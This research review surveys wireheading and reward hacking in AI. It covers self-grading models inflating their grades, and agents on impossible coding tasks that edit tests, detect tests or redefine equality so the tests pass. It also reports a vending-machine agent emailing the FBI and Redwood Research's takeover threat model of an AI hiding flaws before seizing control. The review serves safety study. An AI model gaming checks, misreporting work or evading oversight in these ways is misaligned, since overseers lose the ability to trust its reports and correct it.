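A model that grades itself can wirehead without access to the code that computes its reward, because its grade is the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a proof about when manipulation earns more reward than honest work. Suppose an agent can always take an action that yields the maximum reward of 1, while a step of honest work yields at most r on average, with r below 1. Manipulating at every step earns the highest possible return. Each step of honest work loses at least 1 − r on average, and the agent can't recover the loss later because no reward can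 exceed 1. Manipulation is therefore better whatever the discount factor. Unlike Ring and Orseau's agent, this one knows that manipulation will work, so it doesn't have to reach a threshold of confidence first.

For a language model, each action consists of an answer and the model's own grade for it. A grade of 1 earns more reward than any lower grade, and it earns the same reward whether the answer is good or nonsense. The proof therefore predicts that the model will inflate its grades, but it doesn't show whether the model will keep doing the task.

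Africa and Ting tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They trained each model for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade of itself was used as the reward.

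When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward that ignored its grades, accuracy was about 0.20. Accuracy here means word overlap with a reference summary, and even good summaries rarely score close to 1. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 with the outside reward, so separating the two removed about 40% of the inflation. The rest is ordinary overconfidence, which the outside reward didn't correct because it never rewarded accurate grades. On arithmetic and film reviews, inflation was close to zero or negative once the reward ignored the grades.

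When the grade was the reward, inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarising make manipulation more attractive. A simpler explanation is that inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, so its maximum is lower on a task the model does well.

Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition, a right answer earned nothing by itself, so Mistral may have kept its skill simply because training did not select against it.

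### What delays or prevents collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model gets worse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking the model on a small set of labelled problems and keeping the version with the best score. Another remedy is to train on few problems. When He and colleagues trained their model directly on the 40 problems of a mathematics competition, without the answers, its accuracy rose and stayed up.

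The starting model also matters. A Qwen model that had already trained on worked solutions kept giving most of its rewards to correct answers throughout, while a related base model's rewards were almost entirely wrong by step 200. A Llama base model failed by step 40. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from training with correct labels. He et al. therefore propose using a short run of self-rewarded training, which takes little compute, to choose which model to train.

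Training on only part of each response may also help. *Don't Peek at the Answer* leaves the final answer out of the update, so the vote can change only the reasoning that leads to it. Training then remained stable, and the samples didn't converge on identical reasoning instead.

Developers can also add a term that spreads probability over many answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it must be when the reward is the chance that another sample agrees. With n possible answers, only collapsed policies are stable if the term's strength is below 1/n, and only spread-out policies are stable if it is above n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers these limits are 0.1 and 0.278. Between them, the starting point decides. If one answer leads with a probability M below one half and the others are equally likely, preventing collapse takes a strength above

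n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M).

Preventing collapse requires a strength above 0.178 when the leading answer has 20% of the probability and above 0.278 when it has half, so prevention takes the least strength early in training. Raising the randomness of sampling, another common remedy, changes how fast a model collapses but not whether it does.

A term that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority, because it doesn't change the order of the answers' probabilities. It can only keep the right answer from disappearing. In a test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. It also reduced how often a single attempt succeeded.

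Correcting a mistaken majority requires information from outside the vote. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only proposes an answer, and a formal proof check determines whether it is rewarded. A study by He and colleagues tried a weaker check on puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, but this only required checking some arithmetic, which is much easier than finding a solution. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own errors of judgment. Reward accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. A self-supplied reward can therefore work when the model is a reliable judge of the task, though this evidence comes from small models and one kind of puzzle.

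### Whether the collapsed state lasts

Once all samples agree, every advantage is 0 and the updates vanish, as they do under any constant reward. The vote also makes the collapsed state stable against small disturbances. If a wrong answer has a probability of 99% and one sample in a group gives the right answer, that sample is outvoted and training makes the right answer less likely.

An exploration term strong enough to prevent the collapse may be too weak to undo it. In Hwang and Hwang's ten-answer case, a strength of 0.2 keeps a model from collapsing if its leading answer starts at 20%, but in a model that has already collapsed, it would leave the leading answer at about 76%.

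Switching to a reward based on correct labels could reverse the collapse, but only if the model still sometimes gives right answers. At a success rate of 0.01%, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. The Qwen model that answered 0 to everything still had the right results in its reasoning, but a checker that uses only final answers couldn't reward them until the model gave one as its final answer.

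## What do language-model agents do when a task is missing or impossible?

A language model used as a chatbot or an agent normally receives no reward, because its training has ended and its answers no longer change its parameters. If it has no task, or one it can't complete, its behaviour comes from its earlier training, so this isn't exhausted reward in the strict sense. The cleaning robot would be in the same position if its owner switched off learning and it kept sweeping a clean floor out of habit. An ideal agent with nothing to gain could do anything, but language models tend to behave in a few recognisable ways.

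### Two copies of a model with nothing to do

For its *Claude Opus 4 system card* (May 2025), a report on the model's behaviour and safety, Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other, giving them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. In a sample of 200 conversations, "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

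Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that many different starting points lead to. Anthropic had not trained the model to behave this way. In automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns. But when the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual content appeared.

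Anthropic repeated the test on a series of models for its *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (April 2026), running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. The spiritual ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards, but the newer models found little else to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of its conversations, and Opus 4.6 in 57%. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies ended with a coherent but circular discussion of why they couldn't finish. Some pairs began by inventing a small task but dropped it within a few turns.

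The set-up probably causes some of the near-silence, because two copies that have said goodbye must still produce a message at every turn, just as the robot's program must output an action even when sweeping and waiting are equally good.

How a long conversation between two copies of a model ends depends on the model. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) describes 30-turn conversations in which many models each talked to a copy of themselves, with five open-ended prompts per model. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and kept issuing new versions of them. When prompted to talk about climbing, they eventually repeated the same two lines about how gyms grade their routes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye and exchanged blank messages, until one wrote that trading silence was just the final form of the loop.

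Models other than Claude also reach the spiritual ending. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations with six models, only one of which was a Claude model, and several converged on this ending. The models responded more safely on safety benchmarks after a conversation, and the spiritual state produced the most aligned responses overall.

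### One agent left running

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six models as agents, each running without a partner that could echo it. Each agent had a memory it could write to and a way to message a human operator. Szeider told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each time an agent finished a response, the program started it again with its full history. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run.

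The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, designed a search algorithm based on them, wrote code it had no means of running, then looked for bugs by reasoning through the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

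All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider used low randomness settings, which make repeated runs of a model more alike, so the consistency of the other three models is less surprising than it would be at higher settings.

No agent chose to do nothing, but the instructions discouraged that. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said it must choose what to explore, which was effectively a vague task. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. Cohen and Hutter's reward-maximiser would use all available energy to protect its reward signal, but these agents had no reward to protect, and their tools let them do little besides write notes and messages.

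### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two collections of programming problems so that no correct program could pass. One change replaced an expected answer with a wrong one, such as 5 for a function that should return 4. Another added a second test that contradicted the first. The instructions told the agent to follow the written specification and not to modify the tests, so an agent could pass only by violating them. The honest response was to report the problem and leave the test failing.

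GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger software tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer, and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems whose tests contained one wrong answer. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so they weren't cheating only because the programming was too hard.

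The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on the short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the larger software tasks, wording made less difference, with looser instructions raising GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Letting agents stop and flag the task for a person worked better there, reducing cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

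*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026) reports results for newer models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The models were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed.

| Model | Cheated, out of 120 attempts | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
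|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. Earlier Claude models had cheated on about half of some ImpossibleBench tasks, but those tasks were larger, so the difference doesn't show how much Claude's training had improved.

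The agents that cheated rarely did so by mistake, since in 97% of their attempts they acknowledged in their reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed.

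### A business that was still running

An agent can also give up on a task that is possible, like the robot that wrongly takes a stain to be permanent. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent ordered stock by email and had a helper program to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average result, about $2,218 in cash and stock, but it sold nothing in one of its runs.

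Runs usually went wrong in the same way. A supplier gave a delivery date, and the agent told its helper to restock on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the agent treated the error as a crisis.

In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. The program kept prompting it to continue its mission. It answered first that the business was dead, then that the laws of physics forbade a reply, and finally it gave no answer. An o3-mini agent began describing its commands in words instead of issuing them, and did nothing effective for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank to one second.

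These states weren't always permanent. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages complaining that it had nothing to do. It then began writing a story about a listless agent checking its email. While writing it, the agent noticed the date on a delivery notice, realised that the goods had arrived, and went back to selling.

Removing the daily fee didn't help either. In five runs without it, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often waited for the next day. Waiting cost it nothing, but selling would still have raised its score, so its options weren't equally good, unlike those of the robot on a clean floor.

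All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents break down. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that a newer version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and has an Arena mode that adds competing agents.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that a model's own text pushes it further in the same direction. A language model predicts what comes next from all the text before it, and in a long run it wrote most of that text itself. The essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that Claude has a slight bias towards talk of consciousness and bliss, which is barely visible in one answer but compounds as the model builds on its own output. Suppose a theme has a 1% chance of dominating a message, and each turn raises its odds by 20%. The chance is about 3.5% after seven turns and about 71% after 30. That would explain why conversations that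 ended after seven turns hardly ever became spiritual.

A test with Mythos Preview supports this explanation. When a user sent only "hi", over and over, the model spent about seven turns working out what was happening. It then told increasingly elaborate stories for 50 to 100 turns, after which its replies shrank to single emoji. The user added nothing new, so the escalation must have come from the model and its earlier replies. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, which would have kept more of its mistakes in its input. However, long inputs can also degrade performance in other ways.

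Feedback of this kind can explain why some theme takes over, but not which one. Given the same five prompts, GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and Claude Opus 4.5 discussed self-awareness. This difference suggests that the theme depends partly on a model's *trained persona*, the habits and interests it acquired in training. One prompt in the Alignment Forum post banned frameworks, versions and decision trees and was meant to suppress GPT-5.2's habits, but the copies had still built a branching decision system by turn 22. Under the same ban, copies given climbing as a topic kept to it but analysed each fall as a chain of technical failures.

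Training clearly affects how these conversations end. The experiment also included OLMo, a model with published versions from different stages of training. Copies of versions trained only on example answers often repeated each other word for word. Further training to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs made the conversations more varied. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300, four out of five conversations had become meditative exchanges about listening and waiting.

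In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the author suggests that long conversations gradually undo a model's assistant training and return it to its earlier repetitive behaviour. This explanation fits the earliest OLMo versions better than the later ones, because the meditative style became more common as reinforcement learning went on. With five conversations per version, either trend could be partly chance.

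A model's persona may not reflect a preference. One commenter compares the models to someone who keeps eating crisps because the bowl is there, but would stop if they thought about it. Ozer and Nti found that a model's stated attitudes are also a poor guide to its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a dishonest shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but cheated in 86% of the programming attempts.

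In the open-ended conversations, each model behaved much the same after all five prompts, so the wording of the prompt explains little of that behavior. Wording matters far more for impossible tasks, where adding one instruction eliminated cheating in all five models that had cheated without it. Ozer and Nti's original prompt defined success as both following the specification and passing every test. The agents may have cheated because they thought passing the tests was what the user really wanted.

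The last explanation is that training on programming problems taught the models to pursue a passing score. This would explain why some agents recognised the conflict and cheated anyway. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment, telling the agent that it had failed repeatedly raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. But if the models only pursued a score, the added instruction should not have reduced cheating so much, since the prompt still said that acceptance depended on passing all the tests. A habit of doing whatever seems to count as success fits the results better, because it would lead a model to satisfy a faulty test when the instructions are ambiguous and leave it failing when they are clear.

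Having an acceptable way to stop also greatly changed how agents behaved in both kinds of experiment. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 could end their conversation, they did so before it became spiritual, and GPT-5 cheated far less when it could hand the task to a person. The failed vending-machine agent had no such option, because the program sent it another instruction to continue after every refusal.

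### Experiments that could separate them

Once a conversation between two copies of a model has fallen into a loop, researchers could stop it and replace the copies' messages with a short, neutral summary before continuing, or have two copies of a different model continue from the full transcript. They could also start again with a differently worded invitation to talk freely.

| Main cause | Messages replaced by a summary | Transcript given to another model | New opening prompt |
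|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier text | Loop stops | New model continues the loop | Ending varies with early chance events |
| Trained persona | Same theme returns | New model drifts to its usual theme | Same ending |
| Wording of the prompt | Same theme returns | New model continues the theme | Different ending |

The causes probably combine, in which case the results would show how much each contributes. A version of this test would also work for Vending-Bench. Researchers could give a fresh copy of the same model the cash, stock and emails from a failed run, but not the old messages. If the new copy restocked the machine, the old agent's own text had probably kept that agent from doing so.

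Researchers could test whether training teaches a model to pursue a score by training two copies of an open model on the same programming problems, including some with faulty tests. One copy would earn reward for passing the tests, and the other for following the specification and reporting conflicts. If only the first later cheated on new tasks with ambiguous instructions, the training reward would be the likely cause. The researchers could then tell both copies that the test results would not count. A model that does whatever seems to count as success should stop cheating, but one with a fixed habit of making tests pass should continue.

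## Does capping or satisfying the reward prevent degenerate outcomes?

Agents cheated less on impossible tasks when they had an acceptable way to stop. Designers could also build a stopping point into the reward by rewarding an agent for meeting a few limited needs. Once it had met them, it would gain little from extreme actions.

This reasoning works for an agent that compares its options well. It is less reliable for an agent that learns by trial and error, because such an agent can get used to easy satisfaction before it learns that it could have had the task reward as well.

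### A reward that can't exceed the need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a reward of this kind to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal level called its setpoint. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from all its setpoints. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

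rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

Anything that raises the drive gives a negative reward. Water rewards a thirsty animal, but drinking past the setpoint penalizes it. A satisficer gets no such penalty, however far it overshoots its threshold.

Suppose the cleaning robot's only need is a clean floor, and its drive is h², where h is the share of the floor that is dirty. Cleaning the first half of a completely dirty floor lowers the drive from 1 to 0.25 and earns a reward of 0.75, but cleaning the second half earns only 0.25. This is satiation, where the same amount of work earns less reward as the need shrinks.

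A robot that earned a point for each piece of dirt it swept up could earn more by emptying its bin onto the floor and sweeping again. Under the drive-based reward, covering a clean floor with dirt gives a reward of −1 and cleaning it gives +1, so the robot gains nothing overall. As with rewards for learning progress, the intermediate terms cancel over an episode of T steps, leaving a total reward of D₀ − D_T, which can't exceed the starting drive, D₀.

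This undiscounted total depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. It would be the same for an animal that drank at once and one that nearly died of thirst before drinking. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return over an endless run becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The cap still holds when the animal discounts future reward, but the animal then does best by keeping its drive low throughout. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising discounted deviation from the setpoints, and suggest that this is one reason animals discount.

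The cap also works only if the reward tracks the real need. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its hunger, because digestion takes too long. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy. If a sip appears to remove a drive of 0.25 but removes none of it, the next sip earns a reward of 0.25 again, and the total reward has no limit.

### Agents that could reset their needs

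Metoyer tested whether the cap protects an agent that can change the need itself. The agent moves around a small grid and sees only the squares near it. In DoorKey, it has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns a reward of up to 1, which is higher the sooner the agent finishes.

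The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to grasp things and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent can earn at most 0.75 per episode from satisfying them.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, for two million steps per run. In some runs, an action that normally did nothing reset all three needs to zero. Taking this action was a form of wireheading, because it satisfied the needs without exploring, grasping or opening. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

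| Task | Growth of needs per step | Advantages rescaled in each batch | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. The needs themselves helped. With rescaled advantages, agents with only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with slowly growing needs and no reset solved it in all 20. Adding the reset reduced this to 1 of 20, so agents that could fill their own satisfaction signal did worse than agents without one.

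The agents with the reset kept policies close to random rather than using it all the time. Their typical entropy in DoorKey was between 1.84 and 1.94, where the maximum for seven actions is 1.95. They used the reset on 6% to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when their needs grew quickly, compared with 14% for a fully random agent. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and they usually wandered until time was nearly up. When Metoyer replayed their final policies, the agents collected 93% to 96% of the satisfaction reward available.

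### Why solving the task would have earned more

An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. In DoorKey, an agent that resets its needs once and then follows a 17-step route to the goal earns 0.75 for the reset and about 0.97 for the task. It loses at most 0.03 as its needs grow back, so its undiscounted total is about 1.7.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. In the settings with a reset, the best solution tried on each layout had a discounted return of at least 1.46, compared with about 0.7 for the trained DoorKey agents. These solutions used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. In a simplified version of DoorKey small enough to solve exactly, access to the reset raised the best possible return by only 0.012 or 0.048, depending on how fast the needs grew.

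The calculation assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agents could see only part of it. The agents without a reset had the same limited view, and they still typically solved DoorKey in about 20 steps when their needs grew slowly. Solving it that quickly earns about 0.97 from the task alone, so an agent that ignored the reset and behaved like them would also have earned more than the cap.

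The problem was therefore in the learning, not in what the reward favoured. In earlier examples of wireheading, such as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, abandoning the task is the best choice for a reward-maximiser. Here, an agent able to compare its options would have returned to the task, but in nearly every run the end state lasted until training ended.

Metoyer offers an explanation but hasn't tested it. A random agent with seven actions resets its needs about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so it probably collects most of the satisfaction reward before it has learned anything. Each reset brings an immediate reward, whereas a random agent rarely reaches the goal. Rescaling the advantages in each batch could make this worse, because the frequent rewards for relief would set the scale for the occasional reward for success.

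The training logs fit this account. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with a reset, typically within the first 27,000 steps. Of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only seven showed some learning of the task before declining. The others seem to have reached the goal by luck and never learned to repeat it. The logs can't isolate the effect of rescaling, because without rescaling, even the agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey.

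### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer then charged the agent for each reset, in DoorKey with slowly growing needs and rescaled advantages.

| Cost per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent on resets | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

In the simplified version, an ideal agent stops using the reset once the penalty for using it exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer nevertheless expected the trained agents to keep using it at a penalty of 0.1, and predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. All 20 did, although they learned more slowly than agents without a reset.

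The size of the cap may explain why a penalty of 0.1 was enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, an agent can reset its needs 75 times before the penalties cancel the 0.75 it could earn from relief. With a penalty of 0.1, it can reset them only seven times before losing more than it could earn, and a random agent makes about 91 resets. Random behaviour therefore no longer keeps the agent comfortable, and it has more to gain from changing what it does.

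### What the cap did prevent

Agents also abused their needs without the reset. In some DoorKey runs, they repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. With rescaled advantages, this happened in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

The agents lost reward through this habit. Those that did it at an even faster growth rate received between −1.5 and −1.3 per episode from their needs, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum. An agent can therefore get stuck exploiting a reward even when the cap means it no longer gains from doing so.

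The cap seems to have helped when the advantages weren't rescaled. In that setting, no agent kept picking up the key to satisfy its capped needs. When Metoyer replaced the needs with an uncapped, fixed bonus for each event, agents in all 20 runs exploited it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One was a formula that used the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight of the needs to predict how often agents would exploit the key. It predicted that at most two in ten agents would do so after the discount factor was lowered, but seven did. Another was that agents fell into the habit before they found the goal. But when agents started in the goal's room early in training, 10 of 20 still exploited the key, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. Metoyer also expected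 the habit to appear in KeyCorridor, but agents there dropped it before training ended.

The effect of the reset is too large to be chance, but it comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm. Apart from rescaling, Metoyer used nearly the same training settings throughout. Of these settings, the bonus for random behaviour matters most, because the failed policies were almost random and a smaller bonus might have given a different result. The software also failed to register door openings in the first episode of each training environment. The cap holds despite this error, but Metoyer can't say how much the error affected learning.

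### Satisfying preferences that nobody designed

A designer chose the needs of Metoyer's agents, but training can also leave an AI with preferences its developers didn't intend, such as a wish for high scores from whatever grades its work. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that developers should consider satisfying such preferences when doing so takes few resources, for as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously.

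The essay compares these preferences to hunger. A good person can want food, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Similarly, an AI that wants a high score may deceive its developers only because the developers have made honest work a poor way to get one.

Redwood Research illustrates the danger with a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about an AI called Alex. Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work to earn more reward. The developers catch some of this and train against it, which teaches Alex to hide the flaws better. Eventually they see no misbehaviour, and Alex takes control once it is confident it will succeed. In the alternative version, the developers find out what Alex wants and give it a reward of 1 after each task unless they catch it undermining them. Alex then has little more to gain from taking control.

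Suppose the best outcome that takes few resources to provide is worth 1 to the AI, and being caught or cheated is worth 0. The developers promise the AI an outcome worth S, and it thinks they will keep the promise with probability c. An AI with no other motives should cooperate unless its chance of getting away with subversion is above S × c.

| Value of the promised payment | AI is sure of the promise | AI is 90% sure | AI is 50% sure |
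|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 89% | 50% |

If developers promise the AI a large reward, even a small risk of being caught is enough to deter it, but only if it trusts them to deliver the reward. Doubt removes much of this benefit, because deterring an AI that is 50% sure of receiving 0.99 takes about the same risk of being caught as deterring one that is certain of receiving 0.5.

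To find the right payment, Redwood Research proposes offering the AI real choices on ordinary tasks:

1. The developers pick a task and a neutral outcome for an AI that they catch misbehaving, such as an average reward.
2. They choose how satisfied the AI should be, for example 99%.
3. They offer it either a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, or a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and otherwise the neutral outcome.
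4. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI has no clear preference between the two offers.
5. They repeat this on other tasks until they can predict the payment each kind of task needs.

The developers have to honour every offer, including those they make during the experiment. The procedure also requires a preference they can satisfy separately for each task. They couldn't use it to measure how much the AI values having its parameters stored forever, since they will either store them or not. Some preferences are hard to satisfy, such as wanting to influence the systems that developers deploy, or wanting reward as a means to lasting power.

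Redwood Research expects several benefits besides weakening the AI's motive to take control. Outsiders would find it harder to win the AI over with a better offer. The AI would have less reason to hide what it wants, and later AIs would have more reason to trust developers. Developers may also have moral obligations to the AI.

Satisfying the reward might also improve an AI's work on tasks that people can't easily check. In much AI safety research, for example, an AI that wants a high score may be able to get one with work that only looks sound. If it already had the score, any real wish to help would have more influence on what it did.

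### Objections

People who gave feedback on the essay disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would work less hard. Some saw no reason why it would, while others thought it would and that the plan would almost certainly fail as a result. In theory a small bonus is enough, because only differences in reward affect an ideal agent's choices. But the bonus has to compete with the AI's other motives. Suppose another attempt to fix a failing program has a 10% chance of success. If success is worth 1, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.1. If the AI already has 0.99 and success adds 0.01, the expected gain is only 0.001, and even a slight preference for finishing early could make it stop.

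Redwood Research replies that developers can measure any loss of effort before they adopt the plan, and that a little extra training might restore the effort. The training could also make the AI harder to satisfy, much as people get used to a higher income. The essay adds that an AI that works less hard once satisfied probably isn't pursuing reward coherently enough to be very dangerous. If so, a takeover is less of a worry, but developers still need the AI to do the work.

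A second objection is that the plan could strengthen worse motives. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the first means that the second largely determines what the AI does. The AI would still want to avoid losing its reward, so it would be more cautious than an AI that wanted only power. Redwood Research nevertheless accepts that this objection could be a decisive reason not to satisfy the wish for high scores. Developers would need good evidence that nearly all of the AI's unintended preferences were easy to satisfy, which is harder to get than evidence that one of them is.

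The AI may also not believe the promise. Developers can influence what it believes and often test it with invented situations, so it has reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Even an AI that trusts them might overestimate its chance of taking control. The pricing experiment wouldn't reveal this overconfidence, because the AI is told the odds and doesn't have to judge its own abilities.

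Finally, developers who believe that strange behaviour comes from harmless preferences might become too relaxed and explain away signs of a dangerous preference.

### What researchers have tested

The essay reports two trials of the pricing procedure with Claude Opus 4.6. The model could choose either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It took the donation in one trial and declined to choose in the other. Both times it denied having preferences of this kind, possibly because it thought people would disapprove of them. Neither trial produced a price, and the first had a design error that made the guaranteed option at least as good as the gamble.

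A more basic difficulty is that an AI may hack its reward out of habit, without wanting anything that developers could supply, which is in line with Turner's argument about trained agents. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (April 2026) therefore proposes building in a preference that developers can satisfy. The AI would learn to want a good score on its current task, and this desire would drive any reward hacking during training. Afterwards, developers would tell the AI that its score was guaranteed, hoping that its better motives would then guide its behavior.

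*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (May 2026) describes a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on documents about a fictional AI with a spillway preference. They then trained it on answers to 200 problems in which that AI was told its preference was unmet and decided to cheat. Next, they used reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems, each with a faulty test that rewarded only cheating. Finally, they gave the model ten new problems and told it that it would receive full marks whatever it did.

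| Preparation | Cheating on new problems |
|---|---|
| Documents and example answers | about 10% |
| Documents only | about 100% |
| No documents, general permission to cheat during training | about 50% |
| No documents, instructions during training on how to cheat | about 0% |

The last two rows aren't a fair comparison, because those models had no extra training before reinforcement learning. Specific instructions are also less useful in practice, because developers must know in advance how the model will cheat.

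The 10% figure doesn't show that the promise satisfied a preference the model had. Commenters on *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* pointed out that the model might have learned to cheat under one prompt and not carried the habit over to another. They suggested changing only a few words of the training prompt, so that it said the preference was satisfied. If the model then stopped cheating, the meaning of the promise would be a more likely cause.

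Other results suggest that the model hadn't learned the intended motive. When told that its preference was unmet, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned full marks. The experiment couldn't test for lost effort, because every training problem was flawed and the model didn't learn to do anything more useful.

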